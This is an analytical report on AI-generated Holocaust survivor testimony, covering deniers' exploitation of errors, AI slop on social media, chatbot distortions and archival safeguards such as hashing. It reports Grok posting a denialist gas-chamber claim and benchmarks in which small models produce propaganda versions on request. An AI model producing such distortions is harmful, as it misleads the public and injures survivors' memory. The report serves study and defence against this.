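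Labels can also make people doubt true information. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled AI-generated as less accurate, whether or not they were true. Labeling a headline false lowered its rating about three times as much. Many readers assumed that the labeled headlines were made entirely by AI. A museum that writes "made with AI" beside a translated clip may therefore lead visitors to doubt words the survivor really said.

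General warnings have a similar drawback. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot one but made them more likely to disbelieve real political videos. The videos were short clips of politicians, whom many viewers already distrust. A museum starts with far more credibility, which might protect its genuine recordings from the same doubt, or might mean it has more trust to lose.

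For a useful measure of a label, let *G* be the share of genuine statements that people believe the survivor made, and *I* the share of invented ones:

> Discernment = *G* − *I*

Suppose pupils believe 90% of the genuine statements and 80% of the invented ones, and a warning at the door lowers these figures to 75% and 65%. The museum could truthfully report that its warning reduced belief in invented testimony, but the pupils' discernment is still only 10 points, and they now also believe less of what Rosa really said. A label on each reply could do better if pupils noticed it, but an invented reply that the museum forgot to label might then be more convincing than if there were no labels at all. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that people rated false headlines without warnings as more accurate when other false headlines carried warnings.

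### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the same testimony as a film, as recorded clips matched to viewers' questions, and as generated answers, then tests people's knowledge and trust some months later. A museum would most need this experiment before choosing among the three formats. Recordings like Gutter's already provide most of the material. Editors could make the film by putting his clips in chronological order, existing software could match the clips to questions, and developers could use the same transcripts to build the version that generates answers. A fourth version, in which an AI narrator answers in its own name and plays the clips, would show whether any benefit of generation depends on the AI speaking as the survivor.

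Classes would spend the same amount of time on each version. The later test would cover the history and how critically pupils treat testimony. It would also present twenty statements, some genuine and some invented, and ask which ones the survivor had made. Pupils could then watch an ordinary recording of a different survivor, and the researchers could compare whether pupils who had encountered a generated survivor trusted her less than the other pupils did.

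The size of such a trial helps explain why nobody has run it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions, researchers would need about 390 pupils for each, if they could assign every pupil separately. Pupils in one class share a teacher and influence each other, so each adds less information. With classes of 25, and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between classes, the required number grows by this factor:

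> 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

That makes about 1,330 pupils for each version and roughly 160 classes across all three versions, around three times as many pupils as in Totter's trial. Good tests beforehand would considerably reduce the number needed. A smaller trial could still detect large effects, such as a class confidently attributing half the invented statements to the survivor.

The trial would also expose some pupils to invented statements about the Holocaust. The researchers would have to correct these afterwards, but Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that a correction would not fully work. The researchers could reduce the risk by starting with witnesses to something less terrible, such as the East and West Germans in Totter's trial. Most people of that generation are still alive, so a witness could read the generated answers and mark the wrong ones.

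## Does generated testimony help people who deny atrocities?

In a trial of a model, a witness can mark its wrong answers before they do much harm. Outside a trial, a wrong answer given in a survivor's name may reach someone who wants to prove that survivors lie. Denial means claiming that an atrocity did not happen, while distortion means minimising, excusing or falsifying it. Generated testimony could help people do either in four ways, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

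| Route | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Deniers use an error in an official avatar to discredit real witnesses | Plausible: they have done this with books, but there is no known case with an avatar |
| People dismiss genuine footage as fake | Documented in current wars; plausible for Holocaust recordings |
| Someone attaches false statements to a survivor's likeness | Documented for invented life stories; speculative for a survivor who appears to deny the Holocaust |
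| Invented accounts enter search results and training data | Documented for search results; plausible for training data |

### What deniers did before AI

Attacks on Anne Frank's diary began in the late 1950s. The American writer Meyer Levin had sued her father, Otto Frank, over a stage version, and far-right papers presented the lawsuit as proof that Levin had written the diary. In 1980 West Germany's federal criminal police reported that some corrections on the diary's loose pages were in ballpoint ink, which came into common use only after the war. Dutch forensic scientists then examined the whole manuscript and found it genuine. The only ballpoint writing was on two slips of paper, which a handwriting expert had apparently left among the pages during an earlier court case. The German police stated in 2006 that their report gave no reason to doubt the diary, but deniers still bring up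 the ink.

Anne Frank's diary was genuine, and deniers built their case against it from an expert's notes and other people's quarrel over a play. An AI-generated Anne Frank would give them better material, because its makers really would be publishing sentences she never wrote.

Binjamin Wilkomirski's false memoir was more useful to Holocaust deniers. The Institute for Historical Review, an American organisation that promotes Holocaust denial, reported his exposure in its journal in the autumn of 1998. Deniers argued that if experts and prize juries had believed one man's invented story, other survivors might have invented theirs too. The argument is weak because a journalist and then a historian uncovered the fraud by checking records, and the same kind of checking supports thousands of other accounts. However, the argument is easy to repeat and takes longer to rebut.

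Deniers have also used books by real witnesses. Rudolf Vrba escaped from Auschwitz in April 1944 and helped write one of the first detailed reports on the camp. He later published a memoir with a journalist. In 1985 he testified in Toronto at the trial of Ernst Zündel, a publisher of denial literature, and Zündel's lawyer questioned him about scenes in the memoir. Vrba explained that it was a literary account, not a court document. Deniers have quoted this ever since as an admission that he made things up.

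### An error in an official avatar

Vrba's memoir is the closest precedent for an avatar, because in both cases someone helps a real witness tell the story and may add details. But Vrba was alive and could read the journalist's draft.

Suppose a museum's AI version of Rosa Lindner, a hypothetical survivor, tells a class that she kept her brother's cap until liberation. A panel in the next room explains that the SS took prisoners' belongings on arrival. A denier could film both and post them side by side. The museum would have to reply that the program made up the detail about the cap, and so admit that it publishes things survivors never said. If Rosa herself had misremembered the cap on her 1996 tape, a historian could explain the mistake without that admission.

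A denier looking for an error needs to find only one. If one answer in 200 contained an invented detail, someone who asked 500 questions would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one such answer. A class might never notice the error, but a denier could post that answer alone and leave out the other 499.

Institutions have already released generated material with problems that outsiders noticed. In the SPD's video, Jeanette Wolff claims a distinction she could not have known she would still hold after her death. UNESCO's 2024 paper *AI and the Holocaust* describes a 2023 exhibition in Ashkelon, Israel, where critics found the AI images of Holocaust victims inauthentic, modernised and beautified. These complaints came from people who wanted better remembrance. Deniers could plausibly exploit a flawed official avatar too, but there is no known case of them doing so effectively.

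Such an error is a risk mainly for people who know little about the atrocity and first see the error in a denier's post. Committed deniers already reject the testimony, and historians would not change their minds because of a detail like a cap. Nobody has measured how many people who know little would begin to doubt the survivor because they doubted the avatar.

### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

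Convincing fakes let people dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The clearest recent examples come from wars still in the news.

On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that some accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition abroad immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Investigators confirmed it was authentic.

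They also describe Saeed Ismail, who was 22 when he fled northern Gaza and began raising money online to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation, and he spent hours insisting that he was real. The accusers pointed to the garbled English words embroidered on his blanket, but mass-produced blankets often have misspelled English on them.

These cases show how this happens, though AI was only part of the cause. Alimardani and Rigot report that in June 2025 many Iranians assumed their government was inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths from air strikes, because it had lied to them for decades. People who already distrust a source can find reasons to reject its photographs without new technology, but AI gives them one that sounds technical and is hard to disprove quickly.

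The evidence about Holocaust recordings is weaker. *AI and the Holocaust* warned that deniers could try to discredit real videos by suggesting that archives had made them with AI, so they would not need a fake survivor. German memorials now say that users increasingly doubt authentic documents, but give no figures. Their staff read comments and meet visitors, so their impression deserves some weight, but it can't show how common the doubt is or whether AI caused it.

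Some of this doubt would be reasonable. If nine out of ten concentration camp videos in someone's feed are generated and she can't tell which, she is right to distrust each one, including the genuine one. She needs a way to find out where a video came from, since memorials can't resolve her doubt by telling her to trust what she sees.

Archives are in a better position than Ismail was. Yale received its first survivor tapes in 1981, long before anyone could have generated them, and it can prove this with the tapes and catalogue. A short clip on a phone has lost that history unless provenance tools keep it attached. If a museum also makes a generated version of the same survivor, a denier can truthfully say that the museum makes videos in which she says things she never said. The team behind *Tell Me, Inge …* avoided even a translated voice for Inge Auerbacher because of this risk.

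### Real survivors with false stories

Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland, survived the Holocaust as a child. In 2026 a Facebook post showed a boy in an old-looking photograph and identified him as Kraus, aged eight. It stated that he was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and that the Nazis deported him to Theresienstadt and then to Auschwitz.

Kraus told AAP, Australia's national news agency, that the boy wasn't him. He wore glasses at that age. He was not born in 1936 or in Czechoslovakia, and he never reached Auschwitz, because his train turned away after a bridge was bombed. His memoir is called *Slow Train to Auschwitz*. He called the story "made up, but not totally", Summers reports in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, AAP's fact check of 31 August 2026.

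Summers found several more false images of Holocaust survivors. One was a portrait that supposedly showed Olga Horak at eighteen. Horak survived five camps and died in 2024, and her grandson said the portrait was "absolutely not my grandmother". A picture of Regina Zielinski, whom the Nazis sent to the Sobibor death camp, seems to have been based on a different survivor. Eddie Jaku's son said the images of his father as a boy looked nothing like him. Some of the posts had an AI label, but many did not.

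A false story about Auschwitz could hurt Kraus much as the scenes in Vrba's memoir hurt Vrba. A reader who compared the post with Kraus's real life would naturally conclude that he had exaggerated, unless they realised that he had nothing to do with it. Kraus is alive and could correct the post, but Horak, Zielinski and Jaku have died, so their families or a museum must correct false stories about them.

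At worst, someone could fabricate a convincing video in which a known survivor says that the gas chambers never existed. *AI and the Holocaust* discusses fabricated survivor testimony as a risk but gives no actual case. The techniques do exist. In 2023 someone used a voice-cloning service to make the actor Emma Watson appear to read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and the clip spread from the message board 4chan to other sites. A video of a survivor suddenly denying her whole life story would attract attention, and journalists would check with her family or archive. A small change to her story, such as the wrong camp or a kinder guard, would be less likely to be checked.

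### The flood of fakes

The posts about Kraus are AI slop, mass-produced AI content made mainly to attract clicks. AI slop about the Nazi camps appeared in the spring of 2025, according to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026). Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, said that by the end of the year some sites were getting a new example every minute.

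On 13 January 2026 more than thirty German memorials, museums, archives and umbrella bodies published an open letter to the platforms. Among them were the memorials at Dachau, Buchenwald and Bergen-Belsen and the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on millions of people the Nazis persecuted. The signatories described invented reunions between prisoners and liberators and invented children crying behind barbed wire. The English version, Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), lists what they asked platforms to do:

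1. Act against AI content that distorts history before users report it.
2. Let users report such content as misinformation.
3. Stop accounts that spread it from earning money on the platform.
4. Label all AI-generated content and remove it if its makers break the labelling rule.
5. Work with memorials, archives and experts on better detection.

The third demand is the most promising against people who post for money, because it removes their reason for posting, but it would do little to stop people who spread denial without pay. The second is hard to apply, because a picture of prisoners sharing bread might misrepresent a particular camp on a particular day but show something that did happen elsewhere. A moderator would need a historian's help to decide, which is presumably why the signatories offered to cooperate.

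Rinke and Mackenzie reported for Reuters that Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported labelling the material and removing it where necessary. By late January, TikTok had told the memorials that it wanted to stop the accounts from earning money and introduce "automated verification". According to Groschek, none of the American companies had replied.

*AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (2026) ("AI slop writes history") examines 50 images and 50 videos posted on Facebook between 1 June and 7 August that year. Benjamin Possin collected them while working for the memorial at Neuengamme, a concentration camp near Hamburg. He first searched for Neuengamme and took every recent fake he could find. He then added posts that Facebook suggested and results from general searches about concentration camps, limiting the number from very active accounts.

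| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook's owner, labelled the post as AI | 52% | 16% |
| An AI company's watermark was visible | 2% | 26% |
| No sign of AI use, even in the top comments | 34% | 48% |

Meta had labelled 34 of the 100 posts, although the signatories had asked for a label on every AI-generated post. Users partly made up for this by pointing out the use of AI under about one post in five.

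Possin stresses that these percentages come from a small collection that was not a random sample. Even with a random sample of 50 videos, the true labelling rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 29%. The collection also includes only posts that someone recognised as AI. Labelled posts are easier to recognise, so the real share with a label may be lower than 34%. The difference between images and videos is too large to be explained by chance, though it might not hold on other platforms.

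None of the posts went viral. The median post had 115 likes and four comments, and the most popular had 2,307 likes. Possin thinks the problem is the volume of posts, which came from 60 accounts in his collection alone. Almost all of them addressed an English-speaking audience.

Possin also concludes that the posts romanticise the camps more than they play them down, whereas the open letter's signatories complained of minimising and trivialising. Solidarity between prisoners was the most common theme, in 33% of posts, and 28% showed grateful prisoners with their liberators. Only 18% focused on the perpetrators, and 11% showed dead or badly injured prisoners. Facebook's rules on violent images may partly explain the last figure.

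Prisoners spoke in a fifth of the videos, usually in English. They are also generated witnesses, though most have no name. These clips could distort viewers' understanding of the camps without anyone intending it, because a viewer who sees many of them may come to expect that prisoners comforted each other, and find a real survivor's account of theft among starving prisoners less believable.

### Money and ideology

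The open letter distinguishes content farms, which use the Holocaust's emotional force to earn advertising money, from people who want to dilute the facts or reverse the roles of victim and perpetrator. Content farms probably make most of what Possin and Summers describe. According to Meta's data, most of the accounts Summers checked were in Pakistan. Nearly a quarter of Possin's posts had signs of copying, such as a caption that broke off mid-sentence or ended with the words "See less". A propagandist would probably take more care with the text.

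Location and carelessness are still weak evidence of motive, since either someone in Pakistan or a German extremist could have political aims or want advertising income. Possin could not establish whether the accounts formed a network. In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh (2026) observes that many makers are anonymous and that their reasons probably range from self-expression to money to denial.

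Some generated content plainly serves an ideology. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation responsible for the Buchenwald memorial, told the news agency AFP about pictures of apparently well-fed prisoners, meant to suggest that the camps weren't so bad. *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, by the monitoring group CyberWell, covers 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that the group confirmed as antisemitic. About 66 of them (21.5%) contained hate speech related to the Holocaust. These posts often mocked the Holocaust instead of directly denying it.

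The 307 posts had over 30 million views in total, though a few posts probably account for much of that. Platforms had removed 63.5% of the posts, including 88.2% of those on TikTok and 20% of those on X. CyberWell warns that many violent posts had reached hundreds of thousands of people before they were removed. CyberWell selected only antisemitic posts, so its figures can't show what share of AI content about Jews or the Holocaust is hateful.

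The two motives can support each other. A content farm makes a sentimental video for money, and people with an ideology use the comments below it. In *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception*, Brolich and Neovesky (2026) studied TikTok videos that invite viewers to "wake up" at some moment in history. They compared 1,000 English comments on Holocaust videos with 1,000 on Black Death videos, and classed 149 of the Holocaust comments and 18 of the Black Death comments as hate speech, disinformation or otherwise offensive.

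One of the two researchers classified all 2,000 comments, and the other checked a portion. The difference is large enough that even many classification errors wouldn't erase it. The study shows that the Holocaust attracts more hate than the plague does. But people also post hateful comments under real survivors' videos, and the study didn't include those, so it doesn't show whether AI-generated Holocaust videos attract more hate than genuine ones.

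The motive affects which remedy might work, but matters less to the person depicted. Kraus's false biography would be just as useful to a denier if someone had made it out of boredom. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, an intergovernmental body, defines distortion as an intentional effort to excuse or minimise the Holocaust. By that definition, much of the slop would not count as distortion, even if it leaves viewers with the same false beliefs.

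### Search results, training data and chatbots

Invented accounts can mislead people indirectly if search engines and language models pass them on. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found generated scenes among social media search results for the hashtag "history" and its translations. Some were realistic pictures of events that no camera recorded, and others imitated the view of a person who was there. These findings document only the first part of the process, the appearance of generated material in search results, and they cover history in general rather than invented survivors' accounts specifically.

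The risk is greatest for places that few people have written about. Fifty false accounts would be hard to notice among 50,000 pages about Auschwitz, but they would make up half of the searchable pages about a small camp with only fifty genuine ones. Possin was surprised by how many of his posts were set in lesser-known subcamps.

Language models have filled gaps of this kind with false details. *AI and the Holocaust* reports that when Google's Bard was asked about the 1941 massacres in Liubar, Ukraine, its answer included details from the much better-known massacre at Babyn Yar. ChatGPT made up a "Holocaust by drowning", a supposed campaign to drown Jews in rivers and lakes. If a content farm illustrated that story and developers later trained a model on the posts, the story might appear to have independent support in the training data. Possin found that accounts had already reused some captions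 word for word with different generated pictures. It is plausible but unproven that generated testimony leads models to make false claims about the Holocaust. Developers filter their training data, and nobody appears to have traced such a claim back to a generated testimony.

Chatbots have also produced denial. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, posted in French the old denialist claim that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for disinfection against typhus. The Nazis murdered more than a million people at the camp, most of them in those gas chambers. The post was still visible two days later and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. The Associated Press reported that Grok later posted that the claim was wrong and pointed to the evidence. When the agency tested Grok, its answers about Auschwitz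 appeared accurate.

Paris prosecutors added the post to an investigation of X that they had opened earlier that year. By February 2026, when X's Paris offices were searched, the alleged offences included denial of crimes against humanity, PBS reported. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April, and on 7 May the prosecutors announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. The prosecutors want the judges to place Musk and three of his companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

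Grok's post was dangerous partly because it was so visible. Less visible errors are more common, and they have changed since UNESCO's warning. In September 2023, *High-Risk Memories?* tested chatbots on wartime atrocities in Ukraine and found that they agreed fully with historians in about half of their answers at best. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested newer but mostly small models on 500 contested events from 45 countries in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*. For each event, they wrote a factual version and one that governments or ideological movements have promoted. They then asked the models for eleven kinds of text, such as a news article or a museum label, and had three other models judge which version each answer was closer to.

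| Model | Not closer to the facts, neutral request | Not closer to the facts, when asked for the false version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 11% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 14% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 21% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 97% |

The first column also counts texts that soften the facts or treat both versions as equally valid, so few of these answers may be outright denial. No historians helped to write the reference versions, and the judges disagreed considerably. One failed 8% of GPT-4.1 mini's neutral answers and another failed 28%. Today's leading models are far more capable, so the rates should not be applied to them. Small, cheap models are still relevant because anyone producing thousands of posts has a reason to use them.

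A small Grok model did best on neutral requests, although Grok posted denial on X. A model that does well on average can still give a terrible answer, and on a social platform one such answer may reach a million people. The second column is less surprising, since a person can also write propaganda on request. It shows that these models would save deniers time in writing what they already want to say.

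A pupil can also ask a chatbot an honest question and get a distorted answer. Makhortykh and Elizaveta Kuznetsova call this "routine Holocaust distortion", meaning misrepresentation that nobody asked for. Ulloa, Zucker and Makhortykh (2026) similarly use "prosthetic denial" for the erasure or distortion of atrocity memories through AI. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 people in each country by Makhortykh and Victoria Vziatysheva, 18.6% of American respondents and 12.7% of German respondents said they had used chatbots to find information about the Holocaust. These people may never use a museum's avatar, so the answers general chatbots give could matter more than anything a single memorial builds.

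### Do deniers need any of this?

Denial was already common online in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out and generative AI became widely available. Researchers collected almost 4,000 items about the Holocaust in June and July 2021 for a UN and UNESCO study, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Calls Findings 'Urgent Wake-Up Call'*. More than 16% of the social media posts about the Holocaust denied or distorted it, according to Against Holocaust Distortion's *What can we do to counter Holocaust denial and distortion?*

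Deniers can use genuine documents just as effectively as fake ones. In November 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories examined a claim that more Christians than Jews died at Auschwitz. The claim used a real table of victims' religions, drawn from the camp's death books. Those books recorded deaths among registered prisoners, but the SS never registered most of the Jews it sent straight to the gas chambers. The claim involved no avatar or generated picture, so a museum could not have prevented the misuse by avoiding AI.

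Memorials' own projects are also such a tiny share of the fakes that Facebook users would notice no difference if every museum abandoned them. A museum might spend a year on one generated survivor, while a content farm can post a dozen in a morning.

This is a good reason not to blame museums for the flood, but their mistakes can still do harm. Few people would take an error by *Forgotten Chapters*, the account that appears most often in Possin's collection, as evidence against Holocaust museums. An error by a museum would be more useful to deniers because people trust museums, just as Wilkomirski's book was useful to them because respected people had vouched for it.

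Institutions can also make the fakes look more normal by using AI imagery themselves. Brolich and Neovesky mention an educational campaign that uses AI to make Holocaust survivors look young again. The spammers Summers describes offered invented pictures of survivors as children. Someone who has seen the campaign's images in a classroom has less reason to be suspicious of the spammers' pictures. The World Jewish Congress, which commissioned *AI and the Holocaust* with UNESCO, posted its own AI-generated clip of Anne Frank a year later.

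The best argument for generating testimony is that if memorials don't do it, they leave the subject to others. Makhortykh describes a "mnemonic paradox" in which memorials have put more good information about genocides online than ever, but find it harder to get people to see it. Search engines and feeds don't necessarily favour their pages, and chatbots answer people's questions without sending them to a museum. He lists more responsive avatars of survivors among the possible benefits of generative AI, if developers build them responsibly.

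He is right that memorials can't rely on people coming to their websites. That is a good reason to make short videos, publish transcripts that search engines and chatbots can quote, and work with the companies that build them, but a much weaker reason to write new words for survivors. A memorial can post twenty seconds of Rosa's real testimony, with subtitles, as easily as twenty seconds of a generated Rosa. The real clip may attract fewer viewers, but a denier who checks it against the tape will find that she said it.

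Generating testimony might be worth the risk if it reached many people whom genuine clips could not. Nobody has shown that it does, and the sentimental fakes Possin studied received a median of 115 likes, which is not encouraging. Possin advises memorials to compete through their seriousness, authenticity and evidence-based stories. The Neuengamme memorial already has accounts on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, so it could test the reach of genuine clips by posting them there and counting how many people watch to the end.

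## What safeguards have archives and memorials adopted?

A genuine clip can help rebut a denier only if other people can check it against the original recording. Archives and memorials have binding rules about what their own exhibits may play and what users may do with their recordings. Many of the other safeguards are advisory. Very few of these rules or recommendations apply to a company or hobbyist who uses AI to simulate a survivor's speech without asking an archive.

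### Recorded answers only

The strongest and simplest safeguard now in force is to limit the survivor on screen to what she said on camera. The Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York follows this rule in *Survivor Stories*. According to Mann Publications' *Museum of Jewish Heritage Launches New AI Installation and Web Resource*, the software plays unedited recordings and does not "generate new or composite responses". The ban on composites is useful because even a survivor's real words can be combined into a false account. For example, if a survivor says "we hugged and said goodbye" about a school friend and mentions "my brother Emil" elsewhere, an editor could join the two phrases to describe a farewell to her brother that never happened.

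The Blue Card, a charity for Holocaust survivors in need, helped develop a similar program with the survivor Sonia Warshawski. The charity's leader writes in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the program retrieves Warshawski's words and does not generate new ones. If she never said something, the program stops, and the leader regards this silence as the main purpose of the design.

That claim is slightly too strong, because a matching program can also play the wrong clip. The rule ensures that the survivor said these words, but she may have been talking about something else.

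The Dimensions in Testimony recordings, which Gamber also describes as non-generative, follow the same rule, so it is already common practice. The rule rests on promises such as the Shoah Foundation's and on contracts with museums. No law requires it, and a later director could drop it. Visitors also have to take the museum's word that it complies. A museum could cheaply let them check by publishing transcripts of all its clips. Gutter's recording has about 2,000 clips, and anyone who doubted a reply could search the transcripts.

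Publicity can make the rule harder to notice. Mann Publications called *Survivor Stories* an "AI installation" in its headline. *30 Years of Building Legacies for the Future*, USC Shoah Foundation's annual report for 2025, describes King Charles III trying the "digital avatar" of the survivor Manfred Goldberg, which is an interactive recording. Someone who has read about AI-generated survivors could easily mistake Goldberg for one. Showing the words "recorded answers" on the screen would help prevent that confusion.

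### From the answer back to the interview

A visitor who wants to know what Rosa said just before a clip needs a link to the full interview. Archives already have the information to create one. The USC Shoah Foundation recommends that anyone citing a testimony give the survivor's name, the interview code, and the segment numbers or the tape number and time-code. An exhibit could show the same details beside every reply, with a link that starts the interview a minute before the clip.

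Such links are not yet standard in interactive exhibits. In *Survivor Stories*, as Mann Publications describes it, visitors watch unedited clips but cannot go from a clip to a longer testimony.

It also isn't always obvious what the link should open. For Pinchas Gutter, it could show the original question, the date and the neighbouring answers, and then offer his 1995 testimony to anyone who wants to hear his story in the order he chose to tell it.

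A generative system would need a link for each sentence. If the system only quotes, software can check the quotations by accepting a sentence in Rosa's name only when the same words appear in the same order in her transcript. It would accept "I had his cap in my hand" but reject "I kept it for as long as I could." This check doesn't work on paraphrases. Someone still has to read the linked passage, because a model could attach the time-code of the passage about the cap to the sentence about keeping it, and the link would look like proof.

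The Digital Holocaust Memory Project's *AI and Machine Learning Guidelines* (2023) observed that most research on digital Holocaust projects examines what users see on the screen, and far less examines the hidden processes that decide which data they get. If a museum logged each question, the passages its software retrieved and the final reply, researchers could at least study those processes.

### Who may copy testimony or train a model on it

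The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum has the most explicit ban on AI training. Its website terms, updated on 9 May 2025, prohibit using its content to train, fine-tune or otherwise develop an AI model or system without its written consent. The ban also covers similar technologies "available now or in the future", much as the Shoah Foundation's release form covers media not yet invented when survivors signed it.

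The museum also forbids uses that distort, minimise, deny or glorify the Holocaust. This rule matters because a person can animate a photograph with an existing program, without training a model.

The museum can't take back what companies collected before 2025, and it doesn't own everything on its site. A company that got one of the site's public-domain photographs from another source would not be breaking any agreement with the museum.

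The USC Shoah Foundation restricts copying more than it restricts particular technologies. Its archive terms, revised on 4 February 2026, bar users from copying or downloading interviews without permission, except where the law allows fair use. American judges have disagreed about when training a model counts as fair use, so a company might argue that it needs no permission to train on the interviews.

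The USC Shoah Foundation gives pupils more freedom on IWitness, its teaching site, where they may edit testimonies with the site's own tools. It forbids them to impersonate another person or to combine testimony with falsehoods that could harm someone. It also bans automated programs that request pages faster than a person could, which makes it harder to collect material in bulk for training AI.

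The USC Shoah Foundation attaches a separate set of terms to copies of interviews. Recipients may put an interview on their own website if a copyright notice stays visible on the lower third of the picture throughout. The foundation has no AI clause in these terms. Its ban on harmful falsehoods would arguably cover a fabricated reply, but might not cover a sentimental invention that harmed nobody. The copyright notice is a crude but useful sign of where a clip came from, though it can be cropped out.

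USC, the foundation's parent university, has a wider rule. Its *Artificial Intelligence General Policy* (2026), last revised on 1 September, prohibits using "USC Data" to train or improve another organisation's models unless the university has approved it in an agreement. The policy has no clause on testimony, and this restriction would not stop USC from training its own model.

Yale's Fortunoff archive controls access to its testimonies. Researchers watch them at Yale by appointment or at an access site such as a partner library, according to Cooper Union Library's *About the Fortunoff Archive*. Permission to watch a testimony does not include permission to publish it, according to Yale Manuscripts and Archives' *Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimonies collection of related documents and ephemera*. Catalogues also shorten the survivor's surname to its first letter, as with Hanna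 F. in Langer's book.

Yad Vashem's terms for the material it supplies to IWitness are more open. The terms, which the USC Shoah Foundation publishes, let users download text and images for non-commercial teaching, scholarship and research. A university laboratory that trained a model on those files could argue that this was research, and the permission seems to have been written before anyone expected that argument.

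Keeping testimony in a reading room probably protects it from AI companies better than any clause in the terms of use, but survivors gave testimony so that people would hear it. The Shoah Foundation aims to make its whole collection free to access worldwide, according to its annual report. More than 4,000 of its testimonies are already on YouTube, where people have watched them over 46 million times, for an average of 25 minutes a session. Anyone who can play a testimony can also record it, and a voice-cloning program needs a minute of speech or less. The foundation can sue people who break its terms only if it can find those people.

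Withholding testimony from developers also has a drawback, because a model that can't learn from the best sources will learn from worse ones. People are asking chatbots about the Holocaust regardless of what archives want. Robert Ehrenreich of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Michael Haley Goldman of New Hampshire Humanities report, in the essays edited by Lee and colleagues, that visits from ChatGPT to the museum's online *Holocaust Encyclopedia* rose dramatically in the first nine months of 2025. Since the museum requires written consent, it could compromise by licensing encyclopedia articles to a developer while refusing to license survivors' voices.

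Other libraries are trying to answer such requests together. Leo Lo, dean of libraries at the University of Virginia, started a Statement of Shared Practice with eleven other universities after AI developers began asking for unpublished letters, manuscript drafts and oral histories. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material* describes it as a voluntary twelve-month commitment. A developer refused by one of these universities can still ask one that hasn't signed.

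### How a hash reveals a changed file

To prove that a recording is genuine, archives need provenance that other people can check, which terms of use can't provide. The usual starting point is a cryptographic hash.

A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the text "hello" gives a 64-character string starting with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one starting with 185f8db3.

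Let *H* be the hash function, *f*₀ the file an archive originally stored and *f* the file it wants to check:

> If *H*(*f*) ≠ *H*(*f*₀), the files differ.
> If *H*(*f*) = *H*(*f*₀), they are identical for all practical purposes.

The second line isn't logically certain, because there are more possible files than hashes. But the chance that a different file picked at random has the same SHA-256 hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody has yet found two files with the same hash.

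If someone replaced "they took him away" in the stored file of Rosa's 1996 interview, the file's hash would no longer match the one on record, but the mismatch wouldn't show which words had changed or whether anyone meant harm. Making a smaller copy for a phone also changes the hash, as does restoration, which the Shoah Foundation's annual report lists among its regular work on testimonies. An archive therefore has to keep the original file and its hash, and record which earlier version each later one came from.

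To make short clips verifiable, an archive can divide an interview into pieces, hash each piece, then hash those hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole interview. If there are 1,024 pieces, ten further hashes are enough to confirm that one piece belongs to the interview. But the piece must be an exact copy, and social platforms usually compress videos again on upload, so a twenty-second clip on Facebook would usually fail the test even if every word in it were real.

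A hash also can't show whether Rosa's account is true, who recorded it, or whether someone altered the file before the archive first hashed it. It can't detect a clone of her voice either, because cloning doesn't change the original file.

### Starling Lab and the Shoah Foundation

A person who can replace a file on an archive's server may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford and USC, tries to prevent this by storing both across many computers. Its *History Lab* describes three steps: embedding authenticity information as a record enters the archive, storing the record on a decentralised network, and letting experts verify it and add context.

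The first test, in 2021, used the testimony of Anita Lasker-Wallfisch, who survived Auschwitz as a member of the camp orchestra. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Starling Lab*, her file went onto dozens of servers, in addition to the foundation's ordinary storage. The lab later extended the work to most of the collection at the time. Starling Lab's *Distributed Storage* puts the number at 55,000 testimonies, while Filecoin, the storage network the lab uses, puts it at over 56,000.

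Filecoin also describes registering content identifiers, which are derived from hashes of the files, on blockchains. Blockchains are shared ledgers that many computers keep and that are very hard to alter. If a denier claimed in 2030 that the foundation had generated a survivor's interview with AI, the foundation could show that the file still matches an entry from years earlier, which is good evidence that the file existed by that date. An entry from the early 2020s is especially valuable because no video model of the time could have produced hours of convincing conversation.

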